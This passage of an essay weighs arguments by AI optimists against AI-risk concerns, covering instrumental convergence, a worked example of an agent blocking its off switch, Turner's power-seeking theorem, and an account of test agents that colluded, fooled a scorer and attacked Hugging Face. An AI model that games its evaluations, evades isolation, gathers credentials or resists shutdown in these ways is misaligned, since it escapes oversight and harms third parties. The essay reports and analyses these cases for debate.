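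History also suggests that intelligence brings dangers along with its benefits. Andreessen credits human intelligence with an enormous rise in living standards, but an annotator of his essay at ayjay complains that he lists the successes of science and never mentions the instruments of destruction. The annotator accepts the rise and adds that most of it happened in the past hundred years, but people also developed nuclear weapons in that period.

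None of this makes disaster likely. Being able to do harm is different from doing it, and it helps to separate the two by writing the chance of disaster as a product:

P(disaster) = P(able) × P(goes wrong, if able) × P(no recovery, if it goes wrong)

The chance of disaster can be estimated by multiplying three probabilities: that superintelligence arrives, that something then goes badly wrong, and that people fail to recover. Anyone who expects superintelligence has already set the first close to 100%. If it is 90% and the other two are 10% each, the chance of disaster is 0.9%. These numbers are invented, and fairly optimistic. To bring the result below one in 100,000, the last two probabilities would each have to be around one in 300. An optimist may believe they are that low, but needs reasons that concern control and recovery, because excitement about what AI will be able to do doesn't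 support either estimate.

### Patel's reply to Andreessen

Patel made the argument against Andreessen in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (June 2023), a week after Andreessen's essay came out. If AI will do everything the essay promises, he wrote, it is "something that is potentially more powerful than any human", yet Andreessen assures readers that people will own and control it like any other technology. Patel called the claim that people completely control whatever they build "obviously false". The builders of the Chernobyl reactor didn't want a meltdown, he wrote, and the biologists in Wuhan didn't want to release a pandemic. Nobody has established that the pandemic came from a laboratory, but Chernobyl alone shows that good intentions don't guarantee control.

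Patel's conclusion that losing control of AI could threaten the whole world depends on the power that Andreessen himself attributes to AI. Showing that a loss of control would be fatal is not enough, since Chernobyl was a terrible accident and the world carried on. But an AI as powerful as Andreessen describes could, unlike a reactor, plan around the people trying to shut it down.

Andreessen's defenders can answer that he mostly promises machines that augment people rather than outrank them. This reply has some force, although he also imagines machines doing all existing human labour. But the consistency argument doesn't depend on machines disobeying people. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024), a scientist who has worked on AI, says the more important question is how much power a superintelligence would confer, "either to its user, or to itself".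 A dictator or doomsday cult could do enormous damage with a perfectly obedient one. Nielsen thinks people sometimes persuade themselves that no machine will go rogue and then wrongly conclude that everything will be fine.

Many who make this argument share the optimists' hopes. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder to Andreessen from a venture capital firm that invests in AI, agrees "100%" with his list of benefits. Gary Marcus responded to Andreessen's later manifesto by saying, "I am a techno-optimist, too" (quoted in Jones, 2023). For Marcus, optimism means working on the risks so that the promised benefits arrive. Liron Shapira, who debates AI risk for a living and fears extinction, says in *Liron Goes on Jubilee's Middle Ground to Debate AI Extinction!* that he is more bullish than almost anybody about how good life will get "right before it all goes downhill".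 A writer who answers these critics by listing more benefits is telling them what they already believe.

### "Literally zero"

Prakash Narayanan's debate with Shapira in November 2026 is a good test, because Narayanan's forecast of AI progress is about as aggressive as any critic's. He thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human. When asked for his p(doom), he first said "probably 0%", with maybe 5% on the high end, but he went on to defend zero.

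Some of Narayanan's confidence comes from his definition of doom, which excludes the 5% chance he gives to silicon replacing every human body. He says all biological creatures might die ("It could happen") but completely rules out all humans dying, which is consistent only if people can go on existing without bodies. Anyone who would consider the end of every human body a catastrophe, as most people probably would, can read his estimate of doom as 5%. His position is stranger still because he gave up the e/acc label partly over the movement's emphasis on post-humanism, which he finds "a little bit icky".

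Besides pointing out that somebody has to pay for every data centre, he says recursive self-improvement isn't that powerful because data centres take time to build. He calls the doomers' scenario a "perpetual motion machine", meaning that it keeps accelerating without any account of what drives it. Construction time is a real reason to doubt that AI could take over the world in a week, but a poor reason to be certain about the next 24 years, which leave room for eight rounds of construction even if each takes three years. And the need for funding only restrains AI that loses money. If the systems are profitable, people will want to pay for more of them, including people who would prefer that nobody build more.

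Narayanan supports his estimate of zero by saying that at least four billion people don't believe in doom by 2050, and that "all economists" agree with him. But Noah Smith, billed as a "top economist" on Shapira's show, put the chance at 0.1%. Some people who work on AI are much more worried. In September 2026, Axios reports, AI researchers publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity within ten years, and Anthropic's Jacob Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Neither majority opinion nor researchers' worries settle the matter, but certainty is hard to justify when informed people disagree this much.

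Nielsen suggests that economists and physicists see the problem so differently because their training gives them different intuitions about what remains undiscovered. Physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much potential is hidden in matter, while economists have a feeling for scarcity. Before anyone understood nuclear physics, it would have seemed absurd that bringing together two inert lumps, each safe to carry, could destroy a city. Narayanan spent almost twenty years in investment banking and private equity, and "someone's gotta pay for this" is an economist's intuition. Nielsen's suggestion explains the disagreement but doesn't settle who is right, and he admits that physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity.

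The difference between zero and a very small number matters for another reason. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H), the initial probability of doom, is exactly zero, no evidence can raise it. Someone who started at one in 100,000 and then saw something a thousand times more likely in a world heading for doom than in one that wasn't would move to about 1%. Narayanan starts at zero, so he could not move at all. When Shapira asked him whether an incident much more shocking than the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might change his mind, he replied that he already expects "way, way crazier things".

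It matters for decisions, too. The programmer Casey Muratori asked Shapira whether he would drive to work if there were a 0.1% chance of a crash and any crash would destroy the Earth. Shapira said he wouldn't. Smith, who counts as an optimist in this group, gave the same 0.1% figure.

### What the two sides disagree about

Narayanan and Shapira agree about the technology's near future but disagree about what would follow. There is some evidence that this is typical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show on which many leading AI researchers and executives have appeared. In episodes 1 to 493 (April 2018 to March 2026), they found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

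Two language models broke each guest's case into premises, and a third model reconciled their work. The models then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same guest. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. Within those pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two guests agreed on everything else. If guests disagreed about each topic in proportion to how much they discussed it, the two columns below would match.

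| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| What words mean (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts, and only about one in nine is about values. Optimists and pessimists on the podcast both think extinction would be terrible. Koçak and colleagues illustrate this pattern with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that people get no second chance with an existential risk. He compares permanent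 control of a self-modifying system to a perpetual motion machine, and Narayanan makes the same comparison about doom.

Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which was one of the main grounds for optimism. LeCun and Pinker can use this argument, but it is not open to someone who sees today's AI as a path to superintelligence. An investor who promises superintelligence in a few years and cites LeCun to dismiss the dangers accepts LeCun's conclusion but rejects one of his main reasons for it. Still, those ten arguments are only a small part of the optimistic case. The study found 38 causal stories on the optimists' side, and several are compatible with expecting superintelligence soon. For instance, six arguments relied on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved.

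The study covers a single podcast, whose host chooses the guests, and some of the ten speakers may have dismissed superintelligence years before the current systems existed. It also compares different people with each other, so it doesn't show how many individuals promise superintelligence and dismiss it at the same time. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and the language models that extracted the arguments filled in these premises on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. That is a reasonable way to read people, but it will tend to hide the kind of inconsistency at issue here. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction but not about the comparisons between arguments.

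### Reasons that would make it consistent

An optimist can answer the consistency argument by adding a premise that reduces the danger more than the benefits. Three common premises are that alignment is tractable, that power will stay dispersed, and that intelligence has practical limits.

Alignment fits the requirement best. If developers can get a superintelligence to do what they intend, the rogue scenarios become unlikely and the cures are as achievable as before. Whether they can is an empirical question. But Nielsen's objection about obedient machines applies here. He fears a "recipe for ruin", a set of simple instructions, cheap to carry out, that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably find some if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence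 would make this happen much sooner.

Dispersing power, as Narayanan and Zuckerberg both want to do, makes recipes for ruin more dangerous. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for one company or machine to dominate everybody else, but it also increases the number of people who could use such a recipe. Suppose 10,000 groups have one, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any given year. The chance that at least one group does is about 1% a year and 22% over 25 years. If a million groups have it, the chance is 63% in the first year. These numbers are made up, but the risk does rise as more groups have a recipe. Developers could train AI to refuse requests for these recipes, but then somebody would be deciding what everyone else's AI may do, which advocates of dispersal want to avoid.

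Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tries to keep the benefits of dispersal without this drawback. His essay *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023 in the wake of Andreessen's manifesto, agrees that technology has been overwhelmingly good. But he thinks AI calls for unusual care because it could displace humans as the most capable minds on the planet, and he put his own p(doom) at around 10%. He calls his programme d/acc, with the d standing for defence, and also for decentralisation and democracy. It would speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, fast vaccines and software provably free of certain flaws, whereas e/acc would speed up everything. He argues that if defence is easy, people need fewer controls on each other and a world with many powerful actors is safer.

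Nielsen's analysis supports part of this. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends on the world it arrives in. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to an immune one, so it matters which technologies people develop first. But Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people have built. Self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings might be an example. The only protection against a dominant recipe is not to develop the technology, and d/acc helps little with that.

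Superintelligence may be a similar case, since it is unclear what defence would hold against a much more capable mind. Buterin acknowledges this. He hoped that people might keep up by linking their brains closely to computers, which Nielsen says might help against a rogue machine but also create new opportunities for misuse. In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. The proposal is drastic for a techno-optimist, but it follows from taking his own 10% estimate of the risk seriously.

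### Limits on what intelligence can do

The idea that intelligence has practical limits is harder to use to dismiss the dangers, because those limits would slow the benefits too. If a world of eight billion people is too messy for AI to overthrow quickly, the same messiness would keep AI from making them rich quickly. Andreessen used this idea against both utopians and doomers in the April 2026 conversation that a16z published, which was more consistent than his manifesto.

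Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, takes this approach with some care in his 2026 essay *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer". He finds the label "techno-optimist" almost redundant, like calling somebody a "cooking-optimist", because making tools is what distinguishes human beings. He expects AI to match and probably exceed most earlier general-purpose technologies, a class that includes writing and electricity. But he rejects the idea that a model will one day transform the world at once merely by existing, before people can influence what happens. He accuses many people in AI safety of arguing in a circle when they say that a superintelligence could of course do that because it's a superintelligence.

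That is a fair complaint, and it also applies to anyone who says that superintelligence will obviously cure ageing. Ball avoids the problem by making weaker claims about both the benefits and the dangers. He expects a large transformation that people can steer, with dangers that are also large but manageable, which is consistent. But his objection is aimed at a sudden, all-powerful machine. Buterin's and Nielsen's worries don't depend on one, because a system that falls far short of doing "anything" could still help someone design a pathogen.

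Nielsen partly explains the vagueness that annoys Ball. If people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so their descriptions will leave out the routes that only a superintelligence would find. People who do think of a detailed route also have good reason to keep it to themselves. A real danger might therefore come with few details, but an imaginary one would too, so we can't use this explanation to tell which we face.

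Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the most detailed account of what intelligence can't speed up. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He then lists what would slow it down: experiments on cells and animals take time, some data doesn't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people and laws get in the way. After allowing for these limits, he estimates that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

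This is still a tenfold acceleration, and the limits may not slow harm as much as they slow medicine. A new drug has to pass clinical trials, which exist to protect patients, but somebody designing a weapon would skip them. But a drug company can buy equipment and hire staff openly, while an attacker has to hide. An optimist who relies on practical limits has to show that they slow attackers at least as much as everyone else, and Amodei doesn't claim this.

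He expects AI to improve health almost automatically because powerful forces already push for it, but he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace unless people work to make it do so. The essay largely leaves aside the danger of losing control of AI, though he says at the start that most people underestimate the risks as well as the benefits. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He returned to the risks in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which, according to Platformer, describes in detail how people might lose control of AI or an autocrat might use it to seize power. Together, the two essays make an optimistic case that depends on solving problems he says remain unsolved.

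Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, relies on a different premise, that AI will fail in smaller ways first. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira's account of their October 2026 debate, Korman expects security failures to give people plenty of chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop dangerous development. He accepts that much will go wrong, so his optimism rests on people being able to recover. Ten years earlier, when he was reading Bostrom at Oxford, he had worried about AI doom.

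The demand for consistency applies to people who fear AI and build it anyway. Zuckerberg made this point in his August 2026 letter, and Platformer quotes him as saying he can't understand why anyone who expects AI to end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. Amodei and Altman can reply that someone will build it anyway and that the world is better off if careful people do so first. That would make their position consistent, but the premise that competitors will build it regardless is as open to question as anything in Andreessen's essay, and it becomes truer as more laboratories act on it.

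## Is AI a tool with no aims of its own?

Some optimists accept that superintelligence would be enormously powerful but see no danger of it turning on people, because they think of it as a tool. A crane can lift far more than any person can, but it doesn't decide what to lift. If AI is like that, we would only have to fear the people who use it.

Optimists defend this idea with claims of very different strength. Marc Andreessen says a machine can't have aims. Yann LeCun says AI will have no drive to survive or dominate unless its designers build one in. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, say only that developers can train AI to have the aims they choose.

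### Andreessen's category error

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, meaning that it gives AI a property that things of its kind can't have. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution primed them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

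If this argument is sound, it applies to every future AI, however capable, without any need for experiments. But it assumes that only living things can have goals, which is true only if a goal has to be a felt desire. A chess program isn't alive and presumably feels nothing about winning, but it picks moves by how likely they are to lead to checkmate. It gives up its queen when that helps, and finds another route when its opponent blocks the first. Its opponents do best to treat it as trying to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance", and thought it justified wherever it predicts what a system does.

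An AI system can be dangerous with only the kind of goal a chess program has. It has to choose its actions for their effect on some outcome, do this well in many circumstances, and pursue an outcome that people don't want. It needn't be alive or conscious. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that whether AI systems are truly self-aware is "not load-bearing" for him. He is frightened because something very complex is happening inside these systems that people can neither fully explain nor predict.

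Andreessen's argument is stronger against the story in which a machine wakes up and acquires motives from nowhere. He didn't invent that story, since Vinge wrote of computers that "wake up". But a toaster can't choose anything, so his comparison leaves out the feature that worries people, a software agent's ability to choose one action after another to bring about a result.

### LeCun on drives

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. They argue that the goal itself has to come from something other than intelligence, and in animals it came from natural selection. They say people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors, but female Asian elephants are highly intelligent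 and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants do fight over mates, and LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They argue that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection.

Nick Bostrom agrees with much of what LeCun and Zador say. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. LeCun and Zador infer from a similar view that AI will serve whatever goals people set for it, but Bostrom infers that a very intelligent system could pursue a terrible goal, since its intelligence would not correct the goal.

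LeCun and Zador expect people to use AI as a weapon, and they imagine armies of robots fighting a third world war under human command. But LeCun rejects the idea that the machines would turn on their owners. By October 2023 he was calling fears of extinction "preposterous", according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023).

LeCun has also made a stronger claim, in a tweet quoted by Futurism, that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". A machine with a built-in drive to submit has aims. This fits the AI he wants to build, since *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describes systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". The safety of these systems would depend on their designers giving them the right objectives.

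LeCun recognises the difficulty in his 2022 proposal. In a passage quoted in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he says that the part of the system holding its basic drives must never change through learning, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But fixing the drives would preserve badly chosen ones as well as good ones. Designers would still have to describe submission, or whatever else they wanted, precisely enough for a machine much cleverer than they are.

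In the same series of tweets, LeCun asks why anyone would feel threatened by being in charge of machines smarter than themselves, when politicians and executives lead people smarter than they are all the time. Those leaders can do so because their staff have salaries, reputations and the law to think about, and because a leader who distrusts one expert can ask another. It isn't obvious that either safeguard would work with a superintelligence.

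### Different goals, same means

LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive for power. Their critics reply that a system can seek power without one, because power is useful. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, an online discussion, gives the example of people poisoning the ants in their kitchens. People have no instinct to do this, and most of them probably don't enjoy it, but they do it effectively.

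In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system that pursues goals will tend to protect itself, keep its goals from being altered and acquire resources, unless its designers explicitly counteract those tendencies. Bostrom developed the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), arguing that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

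A small example shows how it works. Suppose an AI agent has to finish copying a company's files by Friday, and that it always takes whichever action makes success more likely. Let p be its chance of success if it keeps running, s the chance that somebody switches it off first, and c the amount by which its chance of success falls if it spends effort on blocking the off switch. Its chances are then:

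Leave the switch alone: (1 − s) × p

Block the switch: p − c

Blocking the switch is the better choice whenever c is less than s × p. If p is 90%, s is 20% and c is 5 percentage points (all invented figures), the agent succeeds 72% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 85% of the time if it blocks it. It therefore blocks the switch, even though it has no wish to live. The calculation doesn't depend on the files, so an agent whose task was to cure a disease would make the same choice.

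The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied in a public exchange in 2019 that the robot has no further reason to survive once the coffee has arrived, and that only incompetent designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. The example partly supports him. If the designers subtract a penalty d for blocking the switch, the agent gains by blocking it only when c + d is less than s × p, so any penalty above 13 points is enough to stop it. Instrumental convergence is therefore a tendency that design can overcome, but the penalty has to cover every way of avoiding a shutdown, including ones nobody thought of, such as hiding the problem that would have led somebody to use the switch.

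### What Turner's theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). They describe the world as a set of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, and a reward function R gives each state a value. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as:

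POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward that an agent starting from s could collect, and E takes the average over many possible reward functions. So a state has high power if it is a good place to start from, whatever the agent's goal is.

Roughly, the theorem is that if one action leaves open a copy of all the options that another action leaves open, plus others, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions. For example, an agent that cares mainly about the long run stays in one final state if somebody switches it off, but can settle in any of three others if it remains on. If four different rewards are shuffled among these four states in every possible way, the "off" state gets the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles. In the other three quarters, the best policy is to avoid being switched off. With n alternatives to the "off" state, that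 share is n / (n + 1), which is 99% when n is 99.

The proof is correct, but it assumes an agent that plans perfectly in a world it knows completely. It also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, but developers choose rewards deliberately, and if they choose well, their system could be among the exceptions. "Power" here means having options, which an agent could keep without harming anyone. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that don't plan perfectly. But Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as evidence about the systems companies actually train.

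The theorem is even harder to apply to language models. Training may leave a model with many habits that worked and no single objective behind them. Many runs also end within minutes, which leaves the model no future to protect. These are good reasons not to deduce from the theorem that a chatbot will resist being switched off. They are weaker for an agent that developers have trained on long tasks by rewarding results, since that training strengthens whatever behavior gets the results. People have to observe such agents to find out whether they seek access and resources.

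### Training a network and raising a child

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Pope argue that developers have far more influence over a neural network than anybody has over another person, an argument that doesn't require AI to have no aims. Developers can look inside a network, choose everything it sees, and repeat the same situation a thousand times to find out which words work, none of which a parent can do with a child. Training also adjusts the network's internal connections directly. In the discussion of the essay, Belrose added that developers can return a network to an earlier state or cut its reasoning short. She and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which they call "a tail risk worth considering" (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*).

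Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that Pope had already won a $50,000 prize for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes more capable and its values diverge from ours. People who fear this scenario often compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced a species that invented contraception. In a long reply to Belrose and Pope under Byrnes's post, alignment researcher Sam Marks agreed that the comparison is misleading in many ways, since training a network probably works quite differently from evolution. Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, defends the comparison. It argues that someone who trains squirrels to breed learns little from their success about whether the squirrels would invent birth control if they could.

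One of Marks's objections was that human evaluators reward answers that look good to them, including some that aren't good. He imagined a model that knows it gets a reward whenever a person presses a "thumbs-up" button. If people press the button exactly when they are happy, nothing in the training shows whether the model has learned to value their happiness or the button. Even a developer with perfect control of the training could reinforce the wrong thing.

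Byrnes expected future systems to keep learning from their own thoughts, so that tests of an earlier version would reveal little about the current one. Belrose replied that developers can let a system learn during the tests and observe what happens. This is a good answer as long as any problems appear during testing.

She and Pope also expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepted that this would work if every generation could make its successor want the right things. He argued that it might not work if developers could only contain each new system with monitoring and other safeguards, because the systems might misbehave once their work became too hard for people to check. Marks thought this was the biggest difference between his view and the optimists', and saw nothing in the essay that justified a figure as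 low as 1%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

AI systems had pursued unintended ends on a small scale for years. For example, METR (2025) reported that models it tested had cheated while aware that users didn't want them to. In July 2026, AI systems pursued unintended ends on a much larger scale.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own commands on its servers and obtained some private data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning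 and collaboration*. They inferred motives from the reasoning that agents write out before they act, so saying that an agent "believed" something means only that it reasoned as if it were true.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answer to any task, but believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got it and fail them for cheating. Most of their effort therefore went into fooling the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how it worked. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), Ajeya Cotra compared this to students stealing an answer key and then looking for the surveillance footage to swap it out. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't contain the check, so the agents gained nothing by trying to fool it. Early reports had said that the agents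 were looking for the answers, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were just trying to complete a task and may not have considered it cheating.

Marks's worry about the button fits the episode well. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at a kind of hacking, but the agents pursued a passing score.

The episode also bears on instrumental convergence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". Omohundro's argument would lead one to expect this behaviour, even though the agents' goal was only to pass a test and nobody had given them a drive for power.

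The agents showed no general instinct for survival, though, and LeCun was right about that. Some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others, even though this risked failing their own tasks. This also fits poorly with the simplest version of instrumental convergence, in which an agent protects itself in order to finish its own job. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, and the willingness to help other agents may have come from the same training.

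The agents also did not behave as if they were conspiring against humanity. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since their efforts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer. Some agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and refused to join. One stopped after noting that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

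The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although Wijk and colleagues say they disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of why it acts. The finding about motive is the best available, but it could change because of these limits.

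### Faulty tests or faulty agents

An optimist can say that OpenAI set this up badly. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents had been told to hack, had no accepted way to give up, and ran without the safeguards that protect customers. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

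These facts show that the same model can behave very differently in different conditions, as Belrose and Pope would predict, and that ordinary precautions help a lot. But a hundredfold reduction is less comforting when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If the reduction applied equally to every agent that joined the attack, seven would remain, and a single agent started the message board. OpenAI also improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation, so the monitor has not yet been shown to catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

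The training record is more troubling for the optimists. OpenAI found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Training reinforced this behaviour and may have made the model more likely to do the same in the tests. So the model was easy to shape, as Belrose and Pope say, but OpenAI shaped it in a way the company didn't intend. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. Cotra thinks focusing only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle".

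People did find the failure, as optimists also point out, but not promptly. Someone at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and the company took another day to connect its agents with the attack. It is unclear whether the next failure of this kind will leave time to put things right.

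The Decoder reports that, besides the Hugging Face incident, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has disclosed agents escaping their test environments to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the model carried out an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests ran with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so these aren't rates for the public product, but they are evidence against the hope that a more capable model will automatically be better at staying within its instructions.

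In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. An optimist can fairly call this a success for testing, because the company caught the fault and held the model back. It is also evidence that the fault was hard to remove, because OpenAI had said in August it was speeding up its work on this problem by training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

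Anthropic's reports are more encouraging. The company rates the risk from misalignment in its models as low, and it says that automated researchers, AI systems that do alignment research, mitigated all ten failures they targeted. This supports Belrose and Pope's hope that each generation can help with the next. The main limitation is that somebody had already identified those ten failures, which can take time. People at OpenAI saw the message board in May, but the company didn't understand what it meant until July. Anthropic is also judging its own products, and even if the risk is low now, it could be much higher once systems are harder to supervise.

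### The tool argument that remains

Andreessen asked in 2023 what the testable hypothesis was. One candidate was that AI systems trained to get results would pursue goals nobody had given them, and would gather access and resources to do so. He thought this impossible in principle, but it happened in July 2026. He could still say that the agents didn't really want anything, and that may be true, but the effect on Hugging Face was the same either way.

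A narrow version of LeCun's claim still holds. There is no sign that intelligence alone produces an urge to dominate, and the agents that gave up their own runs are evidence against a built-in will to survive. His and Zador's further conclusion, that people are unlikely to lose control of their machines by accident, is harder to defend, because OpenAI lost control of about 700 agents for one week in July even though those agents had no urge to dominate anyone.

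The remaining version of the claim is that AI is a tool if its makers succeed in making it one. Most AI agents do the work they are given, some refused to take part in the attack, and training and supervision change behaviour a great deal. These are reasonable grounds for hope about systems that people can still check. But Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate also covers superhuman systems, and justifying it for those systems requires evidence that developers can distinguish a model that does what they want from one that has learned to satisfy the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could tell the difference in July largely because the agents wrote down their reasoning in words people could read and made little effort to hide it.

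## Would a gradual arrival leave time to correct mistakes?

The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, and OpenAI changed its monitoring and training afterwards. Many optimists expect the path to superintelligence to follow the same pattern. They think AI will improve gradually, its early failures will be small enough to survive, and people will learn from each one before a more capable system arrives.

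### A smooth curve can be steep

Altman expects the changes ahead to feel "impressive but manageable", largely because of how the last few years have felt. In 2020, he writes, a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded much stranger than those five years turned out to be. People were amazed when AI wrote a beautiful paragraph, and soon began to wonder when it would write a novel. He says the singularity is a process in which "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He also points out that people found new kinds of work after the industrial revolution.

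People do get used to new technology, but they can get used to its faults without correcting them. Social media feeds spread gradually, and people have had well over a decade to fix them, yet Altman himself calls them misaligned.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that people have adapted even to the AI they already have. In 2025 he asked why there were so few scams, deepfakes and automated crimes, and concluded that most people hadn't worked out what the technology could do. If he is right, the calm that Altman describes came from slow uptake and is little evidence of how well society copes.

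"Smooth" means only that progress makes no sudden jumps. How much time that leaves depends on how fast the curve rises compared with how fast people respond. Suppose an ability doubles every d months, and people take L months to get from noticing a problem to having a remedy in force. In the meantime the ability grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(L/d)

Illinois's governor, for example, signed an AI audit law in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, about 18 months later. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. An AI that could do week-long tasks when the governor signed the law would have a successor that could do five-month tasks by the first audit.

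| Delay before a remedy takes effect | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 5 years | 33,000-fold | 380-fold |

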